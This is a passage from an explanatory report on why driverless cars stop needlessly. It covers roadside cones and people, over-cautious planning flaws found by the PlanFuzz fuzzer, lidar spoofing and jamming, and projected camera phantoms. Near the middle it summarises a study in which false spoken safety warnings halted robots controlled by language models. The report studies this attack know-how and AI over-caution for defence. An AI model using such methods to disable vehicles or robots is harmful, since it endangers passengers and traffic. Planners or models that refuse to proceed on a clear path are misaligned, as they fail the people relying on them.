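| Amina V. | Real obstacle: two men in its path | The men leave, though her car then waited until she contacted support |
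| Doug Fulop | Real obstacle: an attacker within reach of the car | The attacker moves away |
| Sherman Watson | Real obstacle: a man holding the bumper | The man lets go and moves away |
| Stop-sign shirt, shown from the pavement | Imitated instruction | Carr hides the shirt, or software or staff discount the sign |
| Salt circle | Imitated instruction, never tried on an automated car | The planner or remote staff accept a path across the line |
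| Stop-sign shirt, worn by someone stepping into the road | Both | The person leaves the road and the sign goes out of view |
| Impostor directing traffic in a junction | Both | The impostor leaves |
| Cones placed around a car | Both: solid objects that also mark a closed lane | Someone removes a cone, or staff find a gap |

Cones count as both real obstacles and imitated instructions because a car could push one aside with little harm, so they stop traffic mostly through what they mean, as the man who boxed in Waymos in Denver found. The cone on the bonnet is harder to classify because the cause of the 2023 stops is still unknown. It was a real obstacle if the cars reacted to a solid object, but an imitated instruction if they reacted to cones in particular.

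## Planning software that treats a clear road as blocked

In the street cases, cars stopped for an object in their path or for something that looked like an instruction, but planning software can also stop a car when neither is present. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reported the first systematic search for the errors that cause such unnecessary stops. Its lead author, Ziwen Wan, is the doctoral student NPR consulted about the traffic cones a year later.

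Wan and colleagues call the problem semantic denial of service. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, someone floods a website with so many requests that it cannot serve its real visitors. In a semantic attack, the content of the input keeps a computer from doing its task, even though it has capacity to spare. For a driverless car, they define this as making the behavioural planner replace a normal decision with an overly conservative one, so that the trip fails or goes much worse than it should. The car may brake hard, stop permanently, or give up a turn or lane change that its route requires.

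In such a case, the car correctly detects a cardboard box beside the road, but a mistake in the planner's rules leads it to wrongly determine that there is no room to pass. The software keeps running and issuing decisions. The attacker changes only the scene around the car and does not hack the software.

### The attacker's limits

The attacker in this work may only add ordinary objects to the scene, such as a dumped box, a parked bicycle, a pedestrian on the pavement or a car that the attacker drives. The objects must follow basic traffic rules and stay out of the car's path, because the planner should stop for an obstacle directly in front of the car. The attacker does not touch the car's software or feed its sensors false signals. Those methods could expose more flaws but would require special equipment or access.

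Co-author Qi Alfred Chen pointed out in a UC Irvine press release (2022) that objects like these also end up at the roadside by accident, and that a car cannot distinguish those from objects left on purpose. The researchers still treat the problem as one of security as well as reliability, because an attacker can cause the stop repeatedly and choose where it happens. They suggest that a rival company might want to damage a robotaxi service's reputation, or that someone might have a political or financial reason to block traffic. These motives are speculative.

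### Rules for when a car ought to keep going

Over-cautious decisions are harder for a search program to detect than crashes. A stop is unnecessary only if it was safe to go, and no official document defines that for every scene.

Wan and colleagues solved this with what they call planning invariants. Each invariant names a driving situation, a set of conditions on the objects nearby, and the decision that the planner should still make if the objects meet those conditions. In lane following, for example, the planner must not stop if all of the following hold:

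- every static object lies completely outside the lane;
- every other vehicle either follows at a safe distance, no faster than the car, or keeps to a different lane;
- every pedestrian stays off the road and is not heading towards it.

The conditions have exact geometric definitions. A static object is off the road if |l(p)| > w/2 for every corner p of its outline, where l(p) is the sideways distance from the centre of the nearest lane and w is the lane's width. The paper gives invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, junctions with signals or stop signs, parking, and borrowing the oncoming lane to get past a blockage. These invariants are derived from common driving norms, such as the rule in California's driver handbook against blocking the normal and reasonable movement of traffic.

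Every result depends on these rules, and an engineer could dispute some of them. The rule on static objects is hard to object to, but the rule on pedestrians is more debatable. Someone standing by a crossing may give no sign of stepping out until they do, so a careful driver might well wait a moment. However, a planner that waits for as long as the person stands there is clearly making a mistake.

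### How PlanFuzz searches

The authors built a tool, PlanFuzz, that looks for scenes in which a planner breaks an invariant. It uses fuzzing, a method of testing software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs until something fails. PlanFuzz is meant for the developers of driving software, because it needs the planner's source code. It works in four steps:

1. It takes one moment from a simulated drive, with all the information that the planner had at that moment.
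2. It adds random objects and shifts any that violate the invariant's conditions to the nearest position that satisfies them. Vehicles and pedestrians also receive a lawful speed and path.
3. It runs the planner on the new scene and measures how close the code came to the wrong decision.
4. It keeps the scenes that came closest, alters and recombines their objects, and tries again. The search ends when the planner breaks the invariant or when 100 generations have brought no improvement.

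The measurement in the third step makes the search efficient. A planner outputs only "go" or "stop", which doesn't show whether a scene nearly caused a stop. PlanFuzz therefore also examines the comparisons inside the code. If the planner stops whenever the free width falls below 2.11 metres, a scene that leaves 2.2 metres is more promising than one that leaves 2.6, even though the car drives on in both.

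PlanFuzz enters each object with its true size and position, so faulty perception cannot be the cause of a violation.

The tool was tested on three planners from two open-source driving systems. Two came from versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo, which the Chinese robotaxi operator Baidu develops. The third came from Autoware, which the US Department of Transportation has used in its own automated vehicles. Forty simulated drives supplied 28,789 starting moments according to the paper's evaluation section, but 11,912 according to its introduction.

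A separate comparison used starting moments that had already led to a flaw. PlanFuzz found each flaw again in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose fuzzer found none in 24 hours. PlanFuzz took about 4.5 times as long on average without the measurement of the code, and about 3.6 times as long without the step that enforces the invariant's conditions.

### The lane that was too narrow for its own safety margin

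The clearest flaw is in the arithmetic Apollo 5.0 uses to check whether a lane has enough free width before continuing along it. The software starts with the lane's edges as the limits of the free space. It then adds a 0.4-metre safety buffer to each static object, on the side facing the car, and moves the limit inwards if the buffer reaches into the lane. Finally, it compares the remaining width with the car's width, 2.11 metres by default.

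Urban lanes can be as narrow as 2.7 metres. If there are objects just outside both edges of such a lane, the planner calculates:

2.7 m − (2 × 0.4 m) = 1.9 m, which is less than 2.11 m

The planner therefore treats the lane as blocked, although the lane is empty and the car would fit with about 0.3 metres to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the planner has no other way forward, so the car stops and stays there.

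A buffer of 0.4 metres can be reasonable, but Apollo wrongly required it in every lane, including lanes too narrow to provide it. An empty lane could therefore fail the check if it was narrower than 2.91 metres, the car's width plus two buffers.

Autoware had a similar flaw, although its code was quite different. Its buffer was 1.2 metres, three times as large as Apollo's, so it could also fail in much wider lanes. Finding similar flaws in both systems supports the authors' view that developers generally lean towards caution, since a company can lose its reputation or even its business over a single fatal crash.

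### Nine flaws

PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Seven were present in both versions of Apollo, and two were in Autoware.

| Driving situation | Software | What the planner misjudged | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Room between roadside objects | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Room between roadside objects | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Clearance from vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop |
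| Changing lane | Apollo | Whether a vehicle behind occupies the target lane | Car never reaches its destination |
| Borrowing a lane | Apollo | Whether another vehicle is in the way | Permanent stop |
| Borrowing a lane | Apollo | Whether an object blocks the car's view | Permanent stop |
| Junction with signals | Apollo | Whether a standing pedestrian will cross | Permanent stop |
| Junction with signals | Apollo | Whether a departing pedestrian is in the way | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
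| Junction with a stop sign | Apollo | Whether a parked bicycle is waiting its turn | Permanent stop |

Eight of the nine flaws can keep a car from reaching its destination. The other, Autoware's misjudgement of vehicles in other lanes, only makes the car brake hard. The paper attributes just one flaw, in Apollo's check for a blocked view, to a probable coding bug. The rest came from over-cautious settings or logic, which ordinary debugging would probably miss because the code was working as its developers had designed it.

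### Simulations and a test with real sensor data

The researchers then reproduced one flaw of each main type in a simulator, running the complete driving system, including perception and control, more than ten times. In the first case, Autoware detected cardboard boxes beside an otherwise empty road, immediately slowed the vehicle and stopped it about ten metres short of them. The vehicle was still there about 30 minutes later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved.

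In the second simulation, Apollo reached an empty four-way junction with stop signs. At such junctions in the United States, whoever arrives first goes first, so Apollo keeps a list of vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier and waits for them to leave. To decide which of them were in a lane, it used a distance threshold larger than the width of a typical motorway lane. It therefore included bicycles parked off the road and waited for them indefinitely. In the third simulation, a car following Apollo was enough to make it give up a lane change into an empty lane and miss its best route.

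For the test with real data, the team marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park and put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. For safety, a person drove the lidar-equipped Lincoln saloon along the lane. The team later ran the recordings through Autoware, which detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

UC Irvine described this as a test of how driverless cars react to roadside objects, which is slightly misleading because the software never controlled the car. The test shows that Autoware makes the same wrong decision with real lidar data, which is messier than simulator data. But the decision to stop could not affect the recorded drive, so the test doesn't show how a car under Autoware's control would have behaved.

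### What the results mean for commercial robotaxis

Wan and colleagues did not test Waymo, Cruise or any other commercial robotaxi, because PlanFuzz needs a planner's code and those companies do not publish theirs. An outsider without the code would have to find a flaw by chance or by trial and error, as Safe Street Rebel did with its cones. PlanFuzz also cannot prove that a planner has no such flaws. It may miss some that appear only on particular road layouts, and it gives only examples of the scenes that trigger a flaw.

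The best evidence about commercial cars is a passenger's video of a Waymo stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block its way. The planner is the suspected cause because the car's display showed its surroundings correctly, but no official explanation was available to confirm this. The car requested remote help twice, which made the problem worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come.

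The simulated cars had no remote staff, so a stop that was "permanent" in simulation might not be permanent for a robotaxi. It would more likely be a waiting stop, and a remote agent would see a clear road through the cameras. But if the driving system had the final say, as it does at Motional, and applied the same width check to the agent's suggested path, it would reject that path, and someone would have to go to the car.

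### Whether smaller margins would be less safe

The coding bug needs only a patch. Reducing the margins or relaxing the logic could fix the other eight flaws, but Wan and colleagues warn that this may compromise safety, because developers may already have tuned those values carefully. For example, a car may not need a wide margin when passing a cardboard box, but may need all of it when passing a child.

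They suggest making the margin depend on speed instead. A slower car needs less clearance, which is one reason local lanes are narrower than motorway lanes. In the 2.7-metre lane, the car has 0.295 metres on each side. A planner that required 0.4 metres at normal speed but accepted, say, 0.25 metres at walking pace could let the car slow down and drive through, as a human driver would. The objects would then delay the car by a few seconds rather than end its trip.

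Choosing the right values is difficult because they would also depend on the vehicle's size and the state of the road, and the researchers left this for future work. Their other suggestion is to detect suspicious arrangements of roadside objects. Detection alone would not get the car moving, because the planner would still need a safe rule for driving on.

Later tests suggest that a planner can be too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Autoware.Universe, the latest generation of Autoware, at the University of Michigan. As in the PlanFuzz tests, the planner had perfect information about the objects around it. It reacted too strongly to 81 per cent of the vehicles that cut in ahead of it, and it kept too far away from a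 stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane in 67 per cent of cases. But it also crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. It was not cautious enough with aggressive drivers, for instance. When it had the right of way, it often did not yield to them and reacted only once they were in its path. This planner could become less cautious in some situations and more cautious in others, and be safer overall.

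### Whether developers fixed the flaws

All seven Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the newest when Wan and colleagues published. There appears to be no public record of whether Baidu or the Autoware developers later fixed the nine flaws. Tests of newer versions found other needless stops but did not repeat the original scenes.

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo 7.0 with one other vehicle driving nearby. They counted staying still for too long as a failure, along with collisions and missed destinations. In 20,635 simulated test cases, they found 520 hazardous behaviours with 15 underlying causes, 14 of them previously unknown. In at least 156 of the 520, the car stopped and did not move again.

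One cause is the way Apollo handles stop signs. It stops the car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign code can remove that wall. If the planner calculated a new route after the front of the car had crossed the stop line, it classified the car as following a lane. The stop-sign code then never removed the wall, so the car never moved.

Another cause was Apollo's limit on the distance between lanes. Apollo permitted a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were no more than 3.8 metres apart. On one simulated road they were 3.88 metres apart, so the planner could not produce a path into the next lane and the car stopped.

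Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, including these two, and saw no apparent side effects. Some needless stops are therefore easy to fix, though neither of these two involved a safety margin around people or objects. Other causes would take more work. For example, Apollo does not change lanes near a junction, so it can remain stuck behind a stopped vehicle there. Its documentation describes a way to get past after a long wait, but the code does not include it.

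Liu and colleagues found that a car running Autoware could get stuck in a small roundabout if another vehicle edged in at a particular moment. They reported the fault, and the developers fixed it. In another test, the car had a green light but stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light, because the software ignored traffic lights when predicting how other vehicles would move. Autoware's manual lists this as a known limitation.

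Testers may overlook such behaviour because it passes many safety tests. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that a car that always yields at an empty junction will not crash, so it will pass a test that counts only crashes. They call it "irrational overcaution" when a car holds back although it could safely go, and found it in 12.7 per cent of Apollo's tests of merging at a yield sign. Attack researchers have also concentrated on crashes. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues found 341 ways another car's driving could make automated vehicles break safety rules, and most of these ended in a collision.

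*Decictor* (2024) tests for needless changes of plan by checking whether Apollo keeps to its best path after a change in the scene that should make no difference. This is close to the idea of a planning invariant.

### Planners that learn to drive

When Wan and colleagues wrote, planners that learned from data were experimental, and the industry generally relied on programmed rules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the shift since then to end-to-end systems, in which one trained model turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Such a model has no line of code that sets a 0.4-metre buffer, so engineers can't look up the margin or simply change it. Planning invariants still work as a test, because they concern only the scene and the resulting decision. PlanFuzz would need a different way to measure how close the model came to stopping. Wan and colleagues suggest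 using the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output.

Learned planners can also be too cautious. Li and colleagues tested four of them alongside four conventional ones. Two learned planners, MILE and Transfuser, and one conventional planner, Autoware, made no progress in any of the lane-change tests where it was safe to go. Another learned planner, LMDrive, merged ahead of an approaching car. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car should have made no difference. PlanFuzz looks for similar effects, in which an irrelevant object changes the planner's decision.

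*CausalDriveBench* (2026) directly tests whether learned models can tell relevant objects from irrelevant ones. It calls an object active if removing it would change what the car does, and a distractor if it is visible but no single realistic change to the scene would make it matter.

Planners can also make the opposite error and drive into an obstacle. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) compared simulated scenes that were identical except for one obstacle. The learned planner chose a path that ran into the obstacle in 58 per cent of scenes at familiar sites and 65 per cent at new ones. Making such a planner less cautious to prevent needless stops could therefore be dangerous.

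*AutoAgent0* (2026) examined language models driving a simulated car and found that waiting at a blockage helps only if the model keeps reassessing the scene. Otherwise the car stays there until the test runs out of time. Apollo failed in a similar way when it waited endlessly for parked bicycles, because no new information ever led it to reassess.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, extended the idea to simulated household robots controlled by language models. False safety warnings in a robot's audio input could make it stop, even though the model was behaving as its designers intended. They tested seven sets of defensive instructions on four models. Every set that reduced the false stops also weakened the response to real hazards. Some robots stopped less often but still did not continue their task, because they raised false alarms or kept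 acknowledging the warnings. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the problem should be fixed in the system's design, by not passing unverified speech directly to the model that chooses the robot's actions.

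## Interference that blinds sensors or shows them false objects

PlanFuzz gave each planner a perfect description of the road and looked for mistakes in what the planner did with it. Interference with the sensors makes the description wrong before it reaches the planner. People can block information by covering a sensor, dazzling a camera with bright light or jamming a lidar with laser pulses. They can also add false information through sensor spoofing, in which a false signal makes a sensor report something that is not there, such as a wall across the road. A projected picture can do much the same to a camera.

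Blinding a sensor and showing it a false object can both stop a car, but they trigger different responses. If a camera image turns white or a lidar returns only noise, a sensor health check should fail, and the ADS then starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. A convincing false obstacle does not make that check fail. The perception software detects a vehicle ahead and the planner brakes for it, so the car makes a yielding stop while all its sensors appear to be working. A yielding stop should end when the interference does, whereas a fallback may continue afterwards.

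Blinding a sensor does not always make the car stop, however. A lidar receives no echo from the open sky or from a surface that absorbs its light, so some missing echoes are normal in every scan. The car stops if a health check detects that too many are missing. Otherwise, the software may treat the blinded area as empty and drive into whatever is there.

### The covered sensors in San Francisco

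The interference in the best-documented street case required no technology. On the night of 3 February 2024, Robert Moreno and his husband were a couple of minutes into a Waymo ride in San Francisco when a person began trying to cover the car's sensors, just as the traffic light turned green. It was raining heavily, and the couple did not know whether it was safe to get out. Moreno said that they "literally had no control" in ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (2024).

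He pressed the support button, and Waymo's staff spoke to them in the car. The person walked away some minutes later. Waymo later emailed the couple, advising riders to stay inside during an attack until a member of its team arrives, unless they urgently need to leave.

Scott Moura, who directs a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, compared blocking the sensors to blindfolding a driver, who then could not drive. A car with blocked sensors should stay put for the same reason.

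It is less certain that this car stayed stopped because its sensors were blocked. The couple only described someone trying to cover them, and a person that close may also make the car stop to yield. As with the cone on the bonnet, how the car got moving again might have settled the question, but ABC7 did not report it.

The AI Incident Database's *Two Passengers Report Feeling Trapped in Waymo Car During Sensor Obstruction* states more firmly that the individual reportedly blocked the sensors. The entry's machine-assigned labels list the AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional, although a person interfered with the car on purpose. Anyone who used these labels to count deliberate interference would miss the case.

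### How lidar spoofing works

A lidar fires a short pulse of laser light and times the echo. Light travels at a known speed, so the distance to the object is

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between firing and echo. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. An echo after 133 nanoseconds, for instance, means an object 20 metres away. By repeating this in many directions, the lidar builds up a point cloud, a three-dimensional map made of thousands of measured points.

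A basic lidar cannot distinguish its own echo from another pulse of the same kind of light. If another pulse arrives while the receiver is active, the lidar records a point at the distance that matches the pulse's arrival time. Spoofing controls the arrival times so that the false points form a shape. Jamming doesn't need this control because it floods the receiver with so many pulses that the real echoes get lost among random points.

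In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues showed in 2015 that cameras and lidar, which both sense light, were vulnerable to such interference. They listed forcing a car into its minimal risk condition as a possible motive, alongside causing a crash and disrupting traffic. They tested one driver-assistance camera and one lidar indoors. Bright light hid the background from the camera. In some tests the camera needed several seconds to adjust, and under one light source it never did.

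The lidar faced a wall one metre away, and the researchers made it report copies of that wall at 40, 50 and 70 metres. Its tracking software classified the copies as large unknown objects and occasionally as cars, but could not follow them properly. In less than half a second, the software registered one false wall as three new objects. Neither device detected that anything was wrong.

The tests did not include driving software, so they could not show whether a car would have braked. The false objects also appeared no closer than 20 metres, which leaves a slow car plenty of time to react. Petit and colleagues did not test range or moving targets, and they expected that it would be difficult to aim at a small sensor on a moving car.

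### Apollo brakes for a car that is not there

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested how driving software would respond to such false points. They measured what spoofing could do to one lidar in the laboratory, then fed the results into Baidu's Apollo driving software.

At first Apollo ignored the false points. The researchers could reliably add about 60 points across 8 degrees of the lidar's view, whereas a real vehicle can produce a thousand. Apollo uses a neural network to decide which points belong to an obstacle, and it did not classify any of the simple shapes they tried, including a wall, as an obstacle. They therefore searched by computer for arrangements of points that the network would misclassify. This required full knowledge of the network, which they assumed an attacker could obtain by reverse engineering.

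With 60 points, the search produced an obstacle in about 75 per cent of attempts. The tests used 300 moments from a 30-second recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California, and placed the target 2 to 8 metres in front of the car. Apollo classified every false obstacle as a vehicle.

Apollo was vulnerable partly because it flattened the point cloud into a grid seen from above. This lost height information, so real reflections from the road merged with the false points. One obstacle made from 20 false points contained 283 points in all. Cao and colleagues suggested filtering out the ground reflections before the network received the data.

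They then simulated two consequences. In the first, a false vehicle appeared just ahead of a moving car, and Apollo cut the car's speed from 43 km/h to zero within a second. In the second, a car waiting at a red light did not move when the light turned green, because Apollo still detected the false vehicle ahead. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default only if it has at least 15 metres to do so.

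The first result shows that Apollo planned to brake very hard, but it does not show that a real car could have stopped so quickly. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is greater than the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. The simulator did not model physics and moved the car exactly as Apollo planned.

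The frozen-car scenario is more believable because the car is already standing still, so the attack doesn't depend on how the car moves and the attacker doesn't have to aim at a moving target. It is also harder for the car's own checks to catch than a covered sensor, because Apollo would have recorded a normal wait behind another vehicle. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that they had not demonstrated either scenario on a real road.

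### Lidars that vary their pulses

Most early studies used the same older lidar model. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine old and new models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* and found that the threat had grown for some and shrunk for others.

With better equipment, the researchers could add more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees on the older model. A convincing vehicle close ahead needs only about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. An attacker would no longer have to find a weakness in the neural network, as Cao and colleagues had done, because the false points could form the shape of a car.

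But the team tried to add false points on seven lidars and could form a chosen shape only on this one. Another older model fires two pulses at once, so false points appeared in pairs at equal distances. The newer models each have one of two features that prevent an attacker from forging points accurately.

Some lidars vary the time between pulses at random. An attacker who cannot predict when the lidar will fire cannot choose the delay of the false echo, and an error of only 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 metres. The largest error this feature caused ranged from about 5 metres on one lidar, which would badly smear a false car, to 191 metres on another, which would scatter it beyond recognition.

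Other lidars use pulse fingerprinting to check that an echo is their own. One model apparently sends two pulses for each measurement and accepts an echo only if the gap between them is right. Random pulses sometimes matched the gap but produced only 113 false points.

Manufacturers introduced both features to keep neighbouring lidars from disturbing one another, not for security, and this limits the protection. A longer password would need more pulses and therefore more laser power, which must stay low enough to be safe for people's eyes. Varied timing does little against jamming, because jamming doesn't have to match the lidar's timing. Random interference produced only 28 false points on one newer lidar but more than 19,000 on another, where the shape of the laboratory disappeared from the scan.

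The researchers tested the lidars in isolation and used recorded data to estimate how detection software would respond. They did not test whether a car would brake.

### A moving car and a false wall

The group moved its work to a private road for a study it presented in February 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that could find and follow the lidar on an approaching car from 110 metres away. According to their survey, nobody had previously done this from more than 15 metres away, or against a target approaching faster than 5 km/h.

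In the high-speed tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 km/h. The researchers made an older lidar detect a false wall ahead, which contained about 1,000 points on average when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it. The braking distance alone is about 20 metres at 60 km/h, so they argue that a driverless car would have had to brake hard. A false obstacle needs to last only a few scans to cause hard braking.

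They then tested a small research vehicle driven by Autoware. It was travelling at 15 km/h when the false wall appeared, and it stopped short of the wall and stayed there as long as the interference continued. According to the team, this was the first lidar spoofing test on a vehicle that driving software was controlling, and it confirms the basic claim of the 2019 simulations. However, the false wall requires a lidar with a predictable firing pattern, such as the older model on this vehicle.

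The same team could make newer lidars miss real objects but could not make them detect a wall that wasn't there. Interference with one newer model hid a pedestrian from detection software at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Autoware's vehicle, again using its older lidar, failed to detect an inflatable dummy car and drove into it at 5 km/h.

The attack on a lidar with pulse fingerprinting had no clear effect at the distance where braking becomes urgent. At 60 km/h, the software always missed the pedestrian beyond 40 metres during the attack. Between 20 and 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian 50 per cent of the time, but the rate was about the same without interference.

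Removing objects from the sensor data makes a car fail to stop, which is worse than an unnecessary stop. Sato and colleagues recommend that companies check whether sensor data are usable and, if they are not, slow the car down or take other safe action. They expect this to work against jamming because jamming leaves a conspicuous random pattern. A car with this check would be less likely to hit the dummy, but anyone able to jam its lidar could make it slow down or stop.

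More recent research suggests that the trade-off will last. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that individual false points look the same as real ones and that existing countermeasures cannot reliably preserve pedestrian detection. This is consistent with the expectation that jamming is easy to notice, because software may recognise that a whole scan is abnormal without being able to work out what the scene looked like. The paper proposes using more of the lidar's raw signal to rebuild the scene, which could let a car continue instead of stopping. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, also studied the detection of such attacks at high speed and long distance.

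### Pictures of people and signs

Cameras can be fooled more simply, because a picture of an object can look much like the object. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel call such pictures phantoms. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) describes tests in which projected images made driver-assistance systems brake, steer towards oncoming traffic or report road signs that did not exist. In one test with a picture of a person, a Tesla Model X slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour but did not stop, according to Security Affairs.

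Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, later produced a full stop by inserting a stop sign into half a second of an advertisement and playing it on a screen along a campus road. A Tesla Model X driving on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise, detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because it involved a production car on a real road, but a single demonstration gives no success rate.

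The car also had sensors that measure depth, and the sign on the screen had none. The researchers conclude that the software followed the camera when the sensors disagreed. But depth is poor evidence about a sign, because a real road sign is a flat panel and so is a screen. It is more useful against a pedestrian projected onto the road, where a lidar should detect only bare tarmac. To reject the false sign, a car would have to judge from context that it was part of an advertisement, much as it would have to judge the one on Jason Carr's T-shirt.

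*Phantom of the ADAS* proposed a detector that does something like this by examining an object's context, surface and reflected light. It scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of real objects from phantoms and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score comes from the researchers' own images, so it does not show how often the detector would reject a real sign in daily traffic, which would be dangerous.

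Later tests of commercial cars suggest that results from one model may not apply to another. Security Boulevard's *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* also summarises a study of traffic-sign recognition in commercial vehicles. Some attacks from the academic literature succeeded every time against a particular function in a particular system, but the results did not generalise to other systems. One reason is that the commercial systems memorise the location of signs. Hiding a real sign from a system that remembers it after one detection should be hard, because the interference has to work throughout the car's approach. The same memory could make a false sign more effective, because it would need to appear only briefly.

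### How far this reaches robotaxis

These experiments ranged from tests of single sensors to complete vehicles, but none involved a robotaxi in service. The complete vehicles were a research platform and a car with driver assistance.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Did software drive a real car? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | One camera and one lidar, indoors | No | The camera lost its view, and the lidar reported false walls |
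| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | One lidar, then Apollo in simulation | No | Apollo braked hard for a false vehicle and waited behind one at a green light |
| Nassi and colleagues, 2021 | A Tesla Model X on Autopilot | Yes, as driver assistance | The car stopped for a sign on a screen |
| Sato and colleagues, nine lidars | Lidars alone, then detection software on recorded data | No | Only one older lidar accepted a chosen false shape |
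| Sato and colleagues, moving cars | A lidar at up to 60 km/h, then a research vehicle at up to 15 km/h | Yes, the research vehicle | The research vehicle stopped for a false wall |

Robotaxis have several kinds of sensor, and combining their data (sensor fusion) makes deception harder. A false wall in the lidar data has no counterpart in the camera image, and the car's response depends on how its software resolves the conflict. If the car brakes whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by deceiving just one sensor, but would have to blind all of them to hide a pedestrian. If the car brakes only when two sensors detect the same obstacle, a false wall in the lidar data alone won't stop it, but it may hit a pedestrian in dark clothes whom only the lidar detects.

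Real systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, but they still face this choice to some degree. A company that mainly fears collisions will lean towards the first rule and accept more false stops. Disagreement between sensors can also cause a stop by itself, because a car may be designed to fall back when its sensors conflict badly, as the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommended.

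The protection also depends on which sensor carries the most weight. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces sensor attacks through to the car's behaviour, several lidar attacks depend on lidar dominating the fusion. In the Tesla demonstration, the camera prevailed. Sato and colleagues doubt that fusion is an adequate defence, since Level 4 cars rely heavily on lidar. Their road test provides little evidence either way, because the research vehicle detected obstacles with one lidar and did not compare it with cameras or radar. Their argument about cars with several lidars is stronger. Lidars interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so probably only one covers each area, and the extra units may provide less backup than their number suggests.

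Combining sensors has worked well against attempts to falsify the car's position. Many automated vehicles locate themselves by matching lidar scans to a map, and false points can shift the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) described an attack meant to push a vehicle out of its lane this way, but assumed that the vehicle followed a fixed route and located itself by lidar alone. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made the attack effective in cities and indoors, where earlier versions often failed, and also offered a defence. The car makes a second estimate of its movement from its own acceleration and rotation, which a laser cannot alter. A mismatch between the lidar result and this estimate exposes the attack, and the estimate limits the error, so the car does not have to choose between trusting false data and stopping.

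Aiming remains an obstacle, though a smaller one than in 2019. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because it needs precise aim, exact timing and continuous contact with the sensor. The 2025 road tests weaken this claim but do not refute it, because they used costly equipment and a known lidar height on a straight, flat private road. City streets have bends, slopes and other vehicles that block the line of sight. However, robotaxis spend much of their time stopped at lights and kerbs, where the aiming problem mostly disappears.

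Interference other than light can also disrupt a lidar. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigated electromagnetic interference with a lidar's internal parts, including the sensors that monitor its condition, and reported that it could cause malfunctions. Varying the laser pulses offers no obvious protection against this. If a false reading from a monitoring sensor made the lidar report a fault, the car might start its safety fallback even though the lidar could still measure the road correctly.

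For robotaxis with modern lidars, jamming therefore looks like a more plausible threat than a precisely drawn false obstacle. Whether jamming makes a car stop depends on how well the car can drive with its remaining sensors. Before publishing, Sato and colleagues notified companies that make Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles with lidars. The researchers acknowledged that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures.

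Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi has little reason to interfere with its sensors, because a cone or a person in the road will also stop it. Laser interference is invisible and works at a distance, which would matter to someone who wanted to stay hidden. Sato and colleagues suggest that the motive might be to damage a driverless service's reputation, because the technology itself would appear to have failed.

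## Whether a stopped car is at minimal risk

Cones, people in the road and false sensor readings can all stop a driverless car because its designers treated stopping as the safe response to doubt. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. A moving car that misjudges its surroundings can do great harm.
2. A stationary car can do little harm.
3. Stopping therefore lowers the risk whenever the car cannot judge its surroundings reliably.

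Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" as defined in J3016 need not have the lowest achievable risk, as *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* points out (Koopman, 2024). The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, so it doesn't cover delaying a fire engine stuck behind the car.

### Cars that drove into emergency scenes

*Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp et al., 2023), presented at the CPUC hearing in August 2023, reported about 50 written accounts from that year of robotaxis interfering with San Francisco fire crews. It sorted them into five types. In three, moving cars hit or nearly hit people or equipment, entered the crews' working area, or behaved unpredictably near it. In the other two, cars stopped on crews' routes to emergencies or at the doors of a fire station. The city gave no count for each type.

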